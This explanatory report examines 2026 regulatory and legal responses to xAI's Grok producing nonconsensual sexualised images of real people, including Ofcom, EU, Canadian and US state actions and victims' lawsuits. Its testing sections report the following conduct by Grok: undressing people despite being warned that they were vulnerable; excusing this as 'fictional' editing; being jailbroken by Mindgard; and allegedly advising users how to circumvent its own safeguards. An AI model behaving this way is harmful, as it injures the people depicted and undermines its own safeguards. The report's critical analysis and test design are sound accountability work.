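The companies' defence that people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes resembled two exemptions in the Act, one for individuals who use someone's information for purely personal purposes and one for organisations that do so for purely artistic ones. But X and xAI were providing a commercial service, and a user's private reasons do not make that service a private activity. The commissioner found a violation, so the argument evidently did not excuse them.

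Under this Act, the commissioner can recommend changes and make agreements with a company, but cannot impose a fine or a binding order. If a company refuses to cooperate, the commissioner can take the matter to the Federal Court, which can order the company to change its practices and award damages. The finding is therefore closer in legal force to the attorneys general's letter than to a European fine. It carries more weight as evidence than the letter because the companies had to explain themselves during the investigation.

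Evan Solomon, Canada's minister responsible for AI, said on 10 January that the government was not considering a ban on X. In April, after a proposal by the Conservative MP Andrew Lawton, members of Parliament amended Bill C-16, a wide-ranging criminal justice bill, to cover AI-generated intimate images and "nearly nude" ones.

The second change could cover many of Grok's edits, though it is unclear how a court would treat ordinary swimwear. Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party proposed also covering "sexualized or humiliating contexts", such as transparent swimsuits or pictures of someone covered in blood or bruises. Her proposal, which failed, would have covered some cruel pictures with little or no nudity, but "humiliating" is a vague term for a criminal offence and could have caught political satire.

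### American objections

Some American politicians treated foreign governments' action against X as an attack on free speech. When Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said on 9 January that all options were open, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. Musk similarly accused the British government of censorship.

A ban on all of X would have restricted a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom acknowledged that blocking a site would be a "significant regulatory intervention" because of the effect on freedom of expression, and said that the law set a high bar. Luna was objecting to a step that Ofcom could not have taken quickly and showed no sign of wanting to take. The investigation Ofcom opened concerns illegal images, where the free-speech objection is much weaker.

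On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's court case to annul the EU's €120 million fine, Cook and Chan report. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was enforcing them objectively. The fine comes from the earlier case, so a victory for X would not settle whether it mishandled Grok. But a victory could make the Commission more cautious, and Vergnolle notes that European regulators already face "intense pressure" from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

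This kind of objection applied much less to the 35 attorneys general, because they were U.S. officials, not foreign ones imposing their rules on an American company.

### How the letter compares

French ministers, Ofcom, three Asian governments and California had all put pressure on xAI before the letter of 23 January. Their actions make it harder to attribute any change in Grok to the attorneys general, but also gave xAI reason to take the letter seriously, since some of the same demands now had legal force elsewhere.

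The attorneys general had an advantage over several regulators because they could address xAI as both the developer of Grok and the owner of X, and ask for changes to both. Ofcom had to leave out images made on Grok's own website, and the Irish inquiry is confined to X. The British and Canadian data protection cases come closest to the letter's scope, because they cover both companies and do not depend on how much clothing a picture shows.

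The attorneys general also asked xAI to eliminate the existing images and to let X users block Grok from their content. No foreign authority is known to have secured either change. A fine would achieve neither, because the money goes to the government and the images can stay up. Data protection regulators could order both changes if they find a breach. Such an order would help the people whose pictures @Grok had posted more than a large fine would, but it would come long after most of the harm.

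The fastest responses required the least proof. Indonesia blocked Grok ten days after the surge began, and the attorneys general sent their letter after 23 days. The European regulators opened their cases almost as quickly but then had to gather evidence that would survive a challenge in court. The table counts a case as open if the authority had not announced a decision by early December 2026. For most of the fines, the maximum cannot fall below a fixed amount, so a company with little turnover could still owe a large sum.

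| Response | Legal force | Speed | Target | Possible remedy | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 35 attorneys general | None by itself | Sent 23 January | Developer and platform | Voluntary changes, with lawsuits possible later | No public reply; two signatories sued in November |
| Ofcom | Binding | Opened 12 January | Platform | Fine of up to 10% of revenue; court-ordered block | Open, and narrowed in October |
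| ICO | Binding | Opened 3 February | Developer and platform | Order to change; fine of up to 4% of turnover | Open |
| New British offences | Criminal | Creation and request offences in force 6 February | Users and suppliers of nudify tools | Prosecution | Law changed; police guidance in October |
| European Commission | Binding | Opened 26 January | Platform | Fine of up to 6% of turnover; temporary measures | Open |
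| EU ban in the AI Act | Binding | Applied from 2 December | Developers and professional users | Fine of up to 7% of turnover | In force for only a few days |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Binding | Announced 17 February | Platform | Order to change; fine of up to 4% of turnover | Open |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal | Referral 2 January; search 3 February | Platform and its executives | Prosecution | No trial |
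| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Recommendations, with court action possible | Finding in June | Developer and platform | Changes to practices; court-ordered damages | Found that the law had been broken |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Binding on internet providers | Blocks from 10 to 16 January | Grok's website and app | Loss of access to users | Promises from the companies; all blocks lifted by 1 February |

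## What Grok still produced and X still hosted after the letter

xAI acted on parts of the attorneys general's four demands after 23 January 2026, but there is no good evidence that it fully met any of them. Grok was still putting real people in revealing clothes days after the letter, and in June journalists found sexual deepfakes of famous women on its website. The company said in November that it acts against users who try to make such images, but described this only in general terms. X did add a setting in March that lets people stop @Grok from editing their pictures, though it covers only one of several ways to edit them.

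### Tests in the days after the letter

On Monday 26 January, three days after the letter, CBS News tested Grok with a photograph of one of its reporters, who had consented. According to its report, *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, Grok edited the photograph to show the reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the free standalone app and in the tool for verified users on X. The testers used a device in Britain, then a VPN to make it appear to be in Belgium and the United States. The app complied for all three locations, so X's geoblock evidently did not stop it. X's announcement of the geoblock had not mentioned the app.

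A picture of someone in a transparent bikini is more serious than one in an ordinary bikini because the invented body shows through, so laws such as Washington's can cover it.

It is less clear whether the result on X broke the company's promise of 14 January. That promise applied to the @Grok account, and CBS News did not say whether its testers tagged the account or used the Grok chat inside X.

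Grok told the testers that it did not know who was in the photograph and "that's exactly why I treat this as fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how it works. But if Grok did treat people it could not recognise as fictional, that rule was badly conceived, because the people an AI model cannot recognise are mostly private individuals, who probably made up most of those targeted at New Year.

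Reuters produced more useful figures because its reporters counted failed requests as well as successful ones. *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) appeared on 3 February, but only the second of its two rounds of tests, on 27 and 28 January, came after the letter. In that round, Grok made sexualised pictures in response to 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent, compared with 82 percent in the first round in mid-January. Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the two rounds were otherwise alike, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

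Across both rounds, 24 requests did not produce a sexualised picture. The Independent reports that Grok called only seven requests inappropriate. In other cases it did not reply, gave a generic error message or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Some of the apparent refusals may therefore have been technical faults.

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade that person. The Grok prompt published in December did not forbid nonconsensual images of adults. If xAI was still using that prompt, this could explain why Grok complied.

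xAI sent both news organisations its automated reply about "legacy media" lying. It did not answer Reuters' question about what it had changed between the two rounds.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another test that The Verge ran, probably in early February. A male reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes in the app, in the chat inside X and on the website. He did not have to pay, and the website did not require an account. Engadget was unsure whether Grok had by then become stricter about women, which would have been real progress because women were the main targets. A test with one man's photographs cannot settle that question.

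### The move behind payment in March

People without a subscription lost access to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, around 20 March. Users reported that even new accounts had to upgrade before they could make any images, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. Paying subscribers complained that their limits had also fallen, some by as much as 80 percent.

The @Grok account described the trouble as temporary, but its posts are not reliable statements of company policy. An xAI employee, a better source, said the tool would be paid-only "in the near term" and gave no date for restoring free access, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*. The reported reason was that the number of users had grown. Some people on Reddit suspected that abuse and recent lawsuits had prompted the change, but they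 had no evidence from the company.

The paywall probably reduced casual misuse, because it closed the free routes that CBS News and The Verge had used. But the attorneys general had asked for more than a paywall, as Kelley Drye noted. And CBS News had obtained its pictures on X through the tool for verified users, who normally pay.

### Evidence from July to December

In the latest outside test found for this report, from July, researchers at the security company Mindgard got past Grok's safeguards with a fairly simple request and obtained sexual and violent images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The test is evidence of weak filtering but not of nonconsensual images, because the article doesn't show that the pictures were of real people.

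In November Oregon and Virginia alleged that Grok could still make nonconsensual sexual images and, according to The Record, that it "even advises users how to circumvent" its own safeguards. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia also alleged that users had openly traded workarounds and that the companies had not promptly closed them. New Mexico sued on 1 December over sexualised images of children and accused the defendants of ignoring repeated warnings about Grok's safeguards (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*).

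Rankin notes that Oregon and Virginia drew heavily on journalists' investigations. Unless the states also ran their own tests, their allegation may rest on months-old findings, in which case it would add little evidence about what Grok could do in November.

SpaceXSI, as xAI had become, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. This describes what happened on X more fairly than what happened elsewhere. The companies began investigating nonconsensual images on 28 December, and X restricted @Grok on 9 January. But Grok's website was still altering photographs to undress people after the letter, more than a month after the investigation began.

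### What a proper test would need

The four tests differ so much that they cannot show whether Grok improved over the year.

| Date | Tester | Route | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | CBS News | App, and tool for verified users on X | Not given | Transparent bikini pictures of a reporter |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | Not given | 43 | 29 sexualised pictures |
| Probably early February | The Verge | App, website and chat inside X | Not given | A male reporter undressed |
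| Reported 14 July | Mindgard | Not given | Not given | Sexual and violent images, not shown to be of real people |

A better test would start with a fixed set of photographs of adults, both women and men, who had agreed to take part, and a fixed list of written requests. Testers would send each request several times, because an image generator can block a request once and produce the image the next time. They would also decide beforehand what counted as a success, so that swimsuit and nude pictures were counted separately.

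Tests of Grok would need to cover every route: tagging @Grok, the "Edit Image" button, the chat inside X, the website and the app. X and xAI restricted these at different times, so a refusal on one is weak evidence that the others would refuse. Results may also differ between free and paid accounts, and between countries with different laws.

Finally, the testers would repeat all the tests on set dates. Reuters came closest to this, running two rounds and sending the same or similar requests to rival chatbots, but its rounds were too small. A tester would need about 140 requests per round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 82 to 67 percent, or about 700 per round to cover five routes separately.

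Even a very good test result would not prove that Grok was "no longer capable" of making the images, the phrase used in most of the attorneys general's announcements. If Grok refused 300 requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At New Year, @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and 1 percent of that would be 2,000. Testing can find failures and track how common they are, but the attorneys general would have to decide what failure rate to accept.

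Journalists also cannot test the most serious part of the demand, which concerns CSAM, in this way. Making CSAM is a crime in many places whatever the purpose, so the testers used photographs of adults. Someone with legal authority would have to examine xAI's filters and records to check the safeguards for children. Ofcom can demand such records from X, but its case was still open in early December.

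### What remained online

Oregon and Virginia cite a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that almost 30 percent of the images of children in its sample, or about 29 of 101, were still on X a week or more after they had been flagged. If the sample was representative and the Center judged the ages correctly, that would correspond to roughly 6,700 images across X.

The finding does not measure xAI's response to the letter, because the Center checked on 15 January, eight days before the attorneys general wrote. It is also unclear whether "flagged" means that the Center reported the pictures to X or only marked them in its own data. If it reported them, X had ignored a direct warning for a week. Otherwise, X may not have known about those particular pictures, though it certainly knew about the wider problem.

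The Record adds that many of the images remained accessible through separate web addresses after X had removed them. A picture on a social network usually has its own address, separate from the post's, so if the company deletes only the post, anyone with the link can still open the picture. To "eliminate" a picture, as the attorneys general asked, X would have to delete both the post and the image file.

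The best evidence from after the letter is WIRED's report of 11 June that Grok's own website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The site had dozens of them, including some of a US elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). WIRED found them among public creations made with Grok Imagine, and xAI removed the links WIRED had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

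There were only dozens of these pictures, compared with millions in January, but they were explicit images of recognisable people on xAI's own site, more than four months after the attorneys general had asked it to remove such material. xAI could remove the links once journalists had found them, which suggests that it had either failed to find them itself or not looked. Famous women are also the easiest victims for a company to detect, because software can compare a picture with known photographs of them, while private individuals would be much harder to find.

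The reports do not establish when users made these pictures. Either way, xAI had failed to remove them, and if users made them after the letter, its safeguards had also failed.

By then SpaceX was preparing to go public and had told the US securities regulator that its Grok-related legal risks exceeded €460 million, Clubic reports.

None of this shows how many of the pictures, which Conger and colleagues estimated at 1.8 million or more, are still on X, and only X can easily count them.

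### Action against users

The attorneys general wanted xAI to suspend the people who had made the images and report them to the authorities where appropriate. In its November statement, SpaceXSI said it takes "appropriate measures, including actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement". "Actioning" an account could mean suspending it permanently or imposing a much lighter penalty. The passages Rankin quotes don't include the number of suspensions or police reports.

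Also, the statement covers only users who try to break Grok's safeguards. Many of the people who used @Grok at New Year just asked for a bikini picture and got one, so punishing only those who got round the safeguards would miss most of them.

SpaceXSI called attempts to create "this material" a serious crime and said that offenders should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law". This is true of CSAM, but whether it is true of intimate images of adults depends on the jurisdiction. The US Take It Down Act, unlike British law, covers publishing a forgery but not making one. In many American cases, then, the only penalty available would be suspension, at the company's discretion.

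To show that it had met this demand, the company would have to publish how many accounts it suspended over requests to Grok, separately from those it suspended for uploading illegal files. It would also have to publish how many of the accounts suspended over Grok requests it reported, and how many of the requests dated from the New Year surge. For some pictures there may have been no account to suspend, since The Verge's reporter had used the website without one.

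### Letting people refuse

Before the letter, X users had no good way to keep Grok away from their photographs. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025), published on 26 December, found no setting to turn off the new "Edit Image" button. (It also points out that X's mobile app had offered the same function since at least April 2025, in a menu that appeared when a user pressed and held a picture.)

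X's older privacy setting for Grok let users stop X from using their posts to develop its AI, but other users could still ask Grok to edit their pictures (Pretoria News, 2026). Some people may have mistaken the setting for protection against such edits. The newspaper suggested making the account private, limiting who could reply and removing identifiable photographs. Those steps would have helped somewhat, but they required victims to withdraw from public view, which was not realistic for someone like Mikomi, the costume performer whose income depended on X.

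In March X added a switch that lets people block Grok from altering a picture or video they are uploading. Social Media Today reports that X did not promote it, and Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* says users began to notice it in the iPhone app. Engadget was pleased that X had not hidden the switch, but Social Media Today called it "buried". The switch will reach fewer people than it would have if X had announced it.

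The switch is the clearest step X took towards any of the four demands, but it does much less than its label suggests. Engadget, citing The Verge, says it only stops people from tagging @Grok in a reply to request an edit, so they can still request edits in other ways. Because users set the switch when they upload an image, it probably doesn't protect photographs that were already on X.

The switch also protects the route that X had already restricted most in January. It still helps somewhat there, because it does not depend on a filter recognising a sexual request, and it should also stop edits that are cruel but not sexual. But the attorneys general had asked for control over whether Grok could edit people's content or respond to it, and neither outlet says the switch stops @Grok's written replies.

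Social Media Today's view that the new option might save X millions of dollars in penalties seems optimistic, because regulators were investigating what had happened before the option existed. A late, partial remedy is more likely to reduce a fine than to prevent one. It could even count against X, because the switch it added in March was simple and it could probably have offered it with the "Edit Image" button in December.

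## Victims' lawsuits and the federal removal duty

People whose photographs Grok had altered began suing xAI eight days before the attorneys general wrote to the company. As of early December 2026, no judge seems to have decided the main legal question, whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over a picture its own model made. Most known rulings are about which court should hear the cases and whether the victims may stay anonymous. Since 19 May, victims have also been able to make X remove some images under the Take It Down Act, but not ordinary bikini edits.

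### Ashley St. Clair's case in New York and Texas

St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. She wanted damages and an immediate order barring xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her, according to Newsday. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment among her claims. xAI's lawyers moved the case to federal court in Manhattan the same day.

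xAI also sued St. Clair in a separate case in northern Texas. It argued that its terms of service obliged her to bring any dispute with the company or its affiliates in Tarrant County, Texas, KEYT reported. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never heard of a defendant suing someone for announcing that they would go to court. In April St. Clair asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss the case as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*.

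St. Clair's own suit seems to be moving to Texas too. In July a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of a case over nude images made with Grok, finding that the plaintiff's petition to an appeals court was unlikely to succeed. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) does not name the plaintiff, but the details match St. Clair's case.

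O'Connor issued a decision in xAI's suit on 20 October. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), by Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman, discusses the decision alongside other rulings on whether X's terms bind users. xAI's suit is about the contract, so a ruling in it would not settle whether the company is liable for the images.

### The class action in San José

The ABA Journal describes a proposed class action, reported on 26 January, by a woman who had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself. She alleges that Grok changed it to show her in a revealing bikini. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, if a judge agrees that their claims have enough in common. That may be hard to show here because the pictures and the harm they caused vary, although the question of whether Grok was badly designed is the same for every victim.

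What appears to be the same case now has four plaintiffs and is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in the federal court in San José, California. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* summarises their allegations. The South Carolina woman found the altered picture a day after she posted the original on 2 January. An Ohio plaintiff found at least six altered pictures within two days of posting a photograph, and a man from New Jersey found two. All three reported the pictures to X.

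The fourth plaintiff, another woman from South Carolina, does not allege that she uses X. She learned in February that her father had been arrested on CSAM charges, and she alleges that he had used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Those images did not appear on X.

xAI asked Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, presumably those against the father. In late September the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The plaintiffs may also keep their names secret. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported on 30 July that the court found their fear of retaliation reasonable. This could matter to future victims, some of whom would probably not sue if it meant attaching their names to the pictures.

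### Why the terms of service matter

Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue it in northern Texas. The company is not based there, and Goldman told KQED that it was "doing a form of judge shopping". A company with users everywhere has a fair reason to want its disputes heard in one place, but most people who open a social media account would not expect the terms to govern a claim about what strangers did to their photographs with an AI model.

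In the San José case, xAI argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about new terms and had kept using their accounts. The users' lawyers replied that the company had no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. xAI's argument does not apply to people who never had an account.

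Courts have disagreed about these notices. On 15 October a New York judge sent another user's case against X to Texas, partly because he had clicked "Got it". A week later a California judge refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a Grok subscriber, because the notice of the terms was too easy to miss on the sign-up page. Goldman doubts that X would have won the New York transfer as easily if the user had had a lawyer.

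### The Tennessee teenagers' case

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a California federal court on 16 March. They allege that a Grok user turned photographs of them into CSAM without their knowledge. They want damages and an order to stop Grok from producing such images, and they hope to represent other minors.

The victims' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI deliberately designed Grok to make sexually explicit content and left out safety measures that every other major AI company used. They also cite the instruction in Grok's prompt to "assume good intent". That instruction supports a claim of carelessness better than a claim that xAI wanted such images, because the published copy of the prompt also forbade any help with CSAM.

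In August, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action in California. She alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images as training data, so the model learned to make more of them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If she proves this, xAI could not put all the blame on users, because the company chooses its training data.

### Whether Section 230 covers a picture Grok made

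Section 230 dates from 1996. A company can use it to defeat a claim if

1. it provides an online service that many people use;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material; and
3. someone else provided the material.

X clearly meets the first condition, and Grok's website and app probably do too. The third condition is the difficult one, because Congress defined a provider of content as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same picture, and a company partly responsible for creating it loses the protection.

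St. Clair argues that whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The way Grok works supports her argument, because Grok draws the undressed body that makes a fake nude unlawful, and that body is in neither the user's request nor the original photograph.

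xAI can reply that the user chose the woman and decided what to do to her. The same 2008 decision protected "neutral tools" that people use to create unlawful content of their own, and a general-purpose image editor will make a harmless picture just as readily as a cruel one. On this view, Grok resembles a very capable drawing program.

The comparison breaks down because someone using a drawing program has to draw the body, and Grok has reportedly added nudity that nobody requested.

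In December 2024 a California judge held that Section 230 protected X when it used AI to moderate content, in a case brought by an artist whose accounts X had suspended (Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024)). X had used the AI to moderate posts that a user had written, so the ruling does not help it much with pictures that AI made.

The victims seem to have the better argument about making the images. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said it does not protect chatbots' own output, although courts interpret the text of a law rather than its author's later remarks.

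Their argument is weaker when a user downloads a picture from Grok's website and posts it on X, because X is then hosting a user's upload, which Section 230 normally covers. X Corp. might even try to use the same defence for @Grok's replies by arguing that xAI, a separate company, provided them. A judge might not accept that argument, because the two companies were under the same ownership and had built the feature together.

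The day after the Tennessee case was filed, Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that it could test the limits of the law. A ruling against xAI would matter to every company with an image generator.

xAI has meanwhile acted on its view that users are responsible. In July it sued a Grok user who had been arrested, alleging that he broke its terms by making nonconsensual sexual images and CSAM, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The suit could make some abusers think twice. It could also be awkward for xAI's defence, since the company alleges that the man "manipulated Grok to create" the images, and the victims' lawyers also say that Grok created them.

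### The design-defect argument

The victims have a second way around Section 230, which is to sue xAI for selling a dangerous product rather than for publishing a picture. The second condition may not apply to such a claim. In 2021 the same California-based appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The parents objected to how Snap had designed its app, not to anything a user had posted.

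St. Clair alleges that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and the lawyers in the San José case make a similar claim. In many states, the plaintiffs would have to show that xAI could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. They have good evidence, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests that Grok granted in Reuters' tests, and X restricted @Grok within days of deciding to act.

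Product liability claims still face obstacles. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and the law developed mainly for physical injuries, while most of these victims suffered humiliation, fear and distress. xAI will probably argue that the user's deliberate abuse caused the harm. That argument is weaker if the abuse was foreseeable, and the press had reported such abuse in May 2025.

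Some of the other product claims look less promising. A manufacturing defect usually means that one item differs from its design, like a car with a missing bolt, but Grok seems to have worked much the same way for everyone. A marketing defect often means a missing warning, but warning Grok's users would not have protected the women in the photographs.

The design claim does not depend on a statutory definition of nudity, so someone Grok depicted in a bikini could bring it, though she might receive less in damages than someone it depicted nude.

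### The free-speech defence

xAI has made its free-speech argument most directly in Minnesota, where it sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. The state's new ban on nudifying pictures applies when a tool adds realistic "intimate parts", and the penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The US Justice Department supported the company (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)).

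Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) celebrated the second ruling as a victory for "the dignity of the people of Minnesota". The victory is narrower than that suggests, because Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing, nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and on its failure to show irreparable harm. He also said that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. The free-speech question remains open, and xAI has appealed.

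The defence would be weakest in the Tennessee case, because the First Amendment does not protect CSAM made with real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of children who do not exist, but it left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children.

The law is less settled for adults. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images, largely because the ban protected privacy. A fake reveals nothing true about the person's body, so a court might need another reason to uphold a ban on fakes, such as the harm caused by a convincing falsehood.

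xAI also has to be careful about combining its defences. If it argues that Grok's pictures are the company's own speech, it undermines the claim that someone else provided them. It could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to free speech, but it would then be defending a right to make sexual pictures of people who had not agreed.

### The 48-hour removal duty since May

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit applies whether @Grok or a user posted the picture. The Act does not restrict requests to new images, so someone could ask in May for a picture from January to be removed.

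The removal duty works less well for a person shown in many altered pictures, because a second edit of the same photograph does not count as an identical copy. The Ohio plaintiff would have had to find and identify all six pictures, assuming the duty covered them.

Many of Grok's pictures do not qualify. Congress used a definition from a 2022 law, which covers

- uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples;
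- certain depictions of sexual fluids; and
- sexually explicit conduct.

An ordinary bikini picture shows none of these, so X can refuse to remove it without breaking the Act. The transparent bikinis that Grok produced for CBS News are a borderline case, because a court would have to decide whether a body part visible through fabric is "uncovered". The removal duty therefore leaves out much of what the attorneys general asked xAI to eliminate.

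The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. If X ignores a victim's request, the victim can complain to the Commission but cannot sue under the Act. Platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well X is complying.

In June, three weeks after the duty took effect, WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. Even if the website counts as a covered platform, the Act did not require xAI to remove them until one of the women asked. But the finding strengthens the case for covering the website, because the pictures were in a public collection of users' creations, which resembles a forum much more than a private chat does.

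### What Congress did

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without opposition on 13 January, during the scandal. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who shares real intimate images of them without their consent. The bill would extend that right to realistic fakes and allow damages of at least $150,000, so victims would not have to calculate the monetary value of their distress.

The bill would help most against individual abusers. It covers people who knowingly share a fake, or who make or request one in certain circumstances. To use it against xAI, a victim would have to prove what the company knew about the picture and probably overcome Section 230. Because the bill concerns intimate images, it would not give most victims of bikini edits a new claim.

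The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives to become law. The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024, which lapsed because the House never voted on it. This one will also lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Wyden and two other Democratic senators tried a quicker route on 9 January, asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Campaign groups delivered letters with the same demand six days later. Removal would have put immediate pressure on Musk's companies, since many people use X and Grok on their phones, but neither Apple nor Google had to comply. CBS News could still use Grok's app on 26 January. Apple's private threat to remove Grok may have had more effect, because Apple could have carried it out without waiting for Congress or a court.

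## State investigations and the lawsuits of November 2026

By early December 2026, three of the states that signed the January letter had sued over Grok's images. Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November, and New Mexico followed on 1 December. The city of Baltimore had sued in March, and California and Arizona had opened investigations in January. None of these governments seems to have won a judgment or announced a settlement.

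### California, Arizona and Florida

California announced its investigation on 14 January, hours before X said that @Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) quotes Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, as urging xAI to "take immediate action". On 16 January he sent the cease-and-desist letter, which gave the company until 21 January to confirm the steps it was taking.

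The California Attorney General demanded that xAI stop

- creating or disclosing sexually explicit digital images of people who had not consented or were minors;
- helping anyone else to do so; and
- creating, or helping to create or distribute, images of anyone who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in real or simulated sexual conduct.

Bonta cited a section of the Civil Code that lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves, and parts of the Penal Code on CSAM and intimate images. He also cited section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under that section, so Bonta could use the other provisions as the basis for a civil case against the company.

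California's demands had more legal force than the joint letter but covered less. They concerned sexually explicit material and sexual conduct, so xAI could probably have met them while still letting users make images of strangers in ordinary bikinis, which the 35 attorneys general had also asked it to stop.

Bonta's announcement is also inconsistent. It states that xAI's actions violate California law but quotes him calling the material "potentially illegal". The cautious wording seems more appropriate because his office had announced its investigation only two days earlier.

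The investigation was still open in late April, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). By then, SpaceX was warning investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries. Bonta does not appear to have sued or settled since, and neither side seems to have published xAI's answer to his letter.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened an investigation in January and does not seem to have announced a result. The Wisconsin Department of Justice also lists her as a signatory to the joint letter. Florida's office was in contact with X in January but has announced no agreement or lawsuit over Grok. Attorneys general often say nothing about an investigation until they sue, settle or close it, so little can be concluded from the lack of announcements.

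### Baltimore's lawsuit

Baltimore sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX on 24 March. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the city's lawyers called Baltimore the largest city to sue over Grok's deepfakes. The city relied on its own consumer protection ordinance, which takes its definitions from Maryland's state law.

The City of Baltimore makes two separate arguments. One is that X and xAI deceived users by claiming to prohibit nonconsensual sexual images and the sexual exploitation of children while xAI's own model was producing both. The city does not have to show that any resident believed those claims, because Maryland law prohibits deceptive practices "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled".

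The city's other argument is unfairness, which does not require a false statement. The city says that Grok causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, because it can make a sexual picture of someone who has never used it and does not know about the request. This argument fits the victims' situation much better, because a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to Grok's website was not harmed by trusting X's rules, which she may never have read.

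Baltimore also describes Grok as the creator of the images and "not merely a passive tool". The city was probably anticipating a Section 230 defence, which depends on someone else having provided the content.

The city's complaint is less careful with numbers. It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts, but the population and user figures it cites give about 173,000. The difference is minor, but nobody knows how many of those residents saw one of the pictures. The complaint also says that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days after Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's eleven-day period began two days before his post. This error makes the post, which the city treats as advertising for the editing tool, look more important than the evidence allows.

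Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better under state consumer protection law than under local law alone. Baltimore has reduced that disadvantage by copying the state's definitions, but a judge may still ask how far a city's rules can govern a product that people use everywhere.

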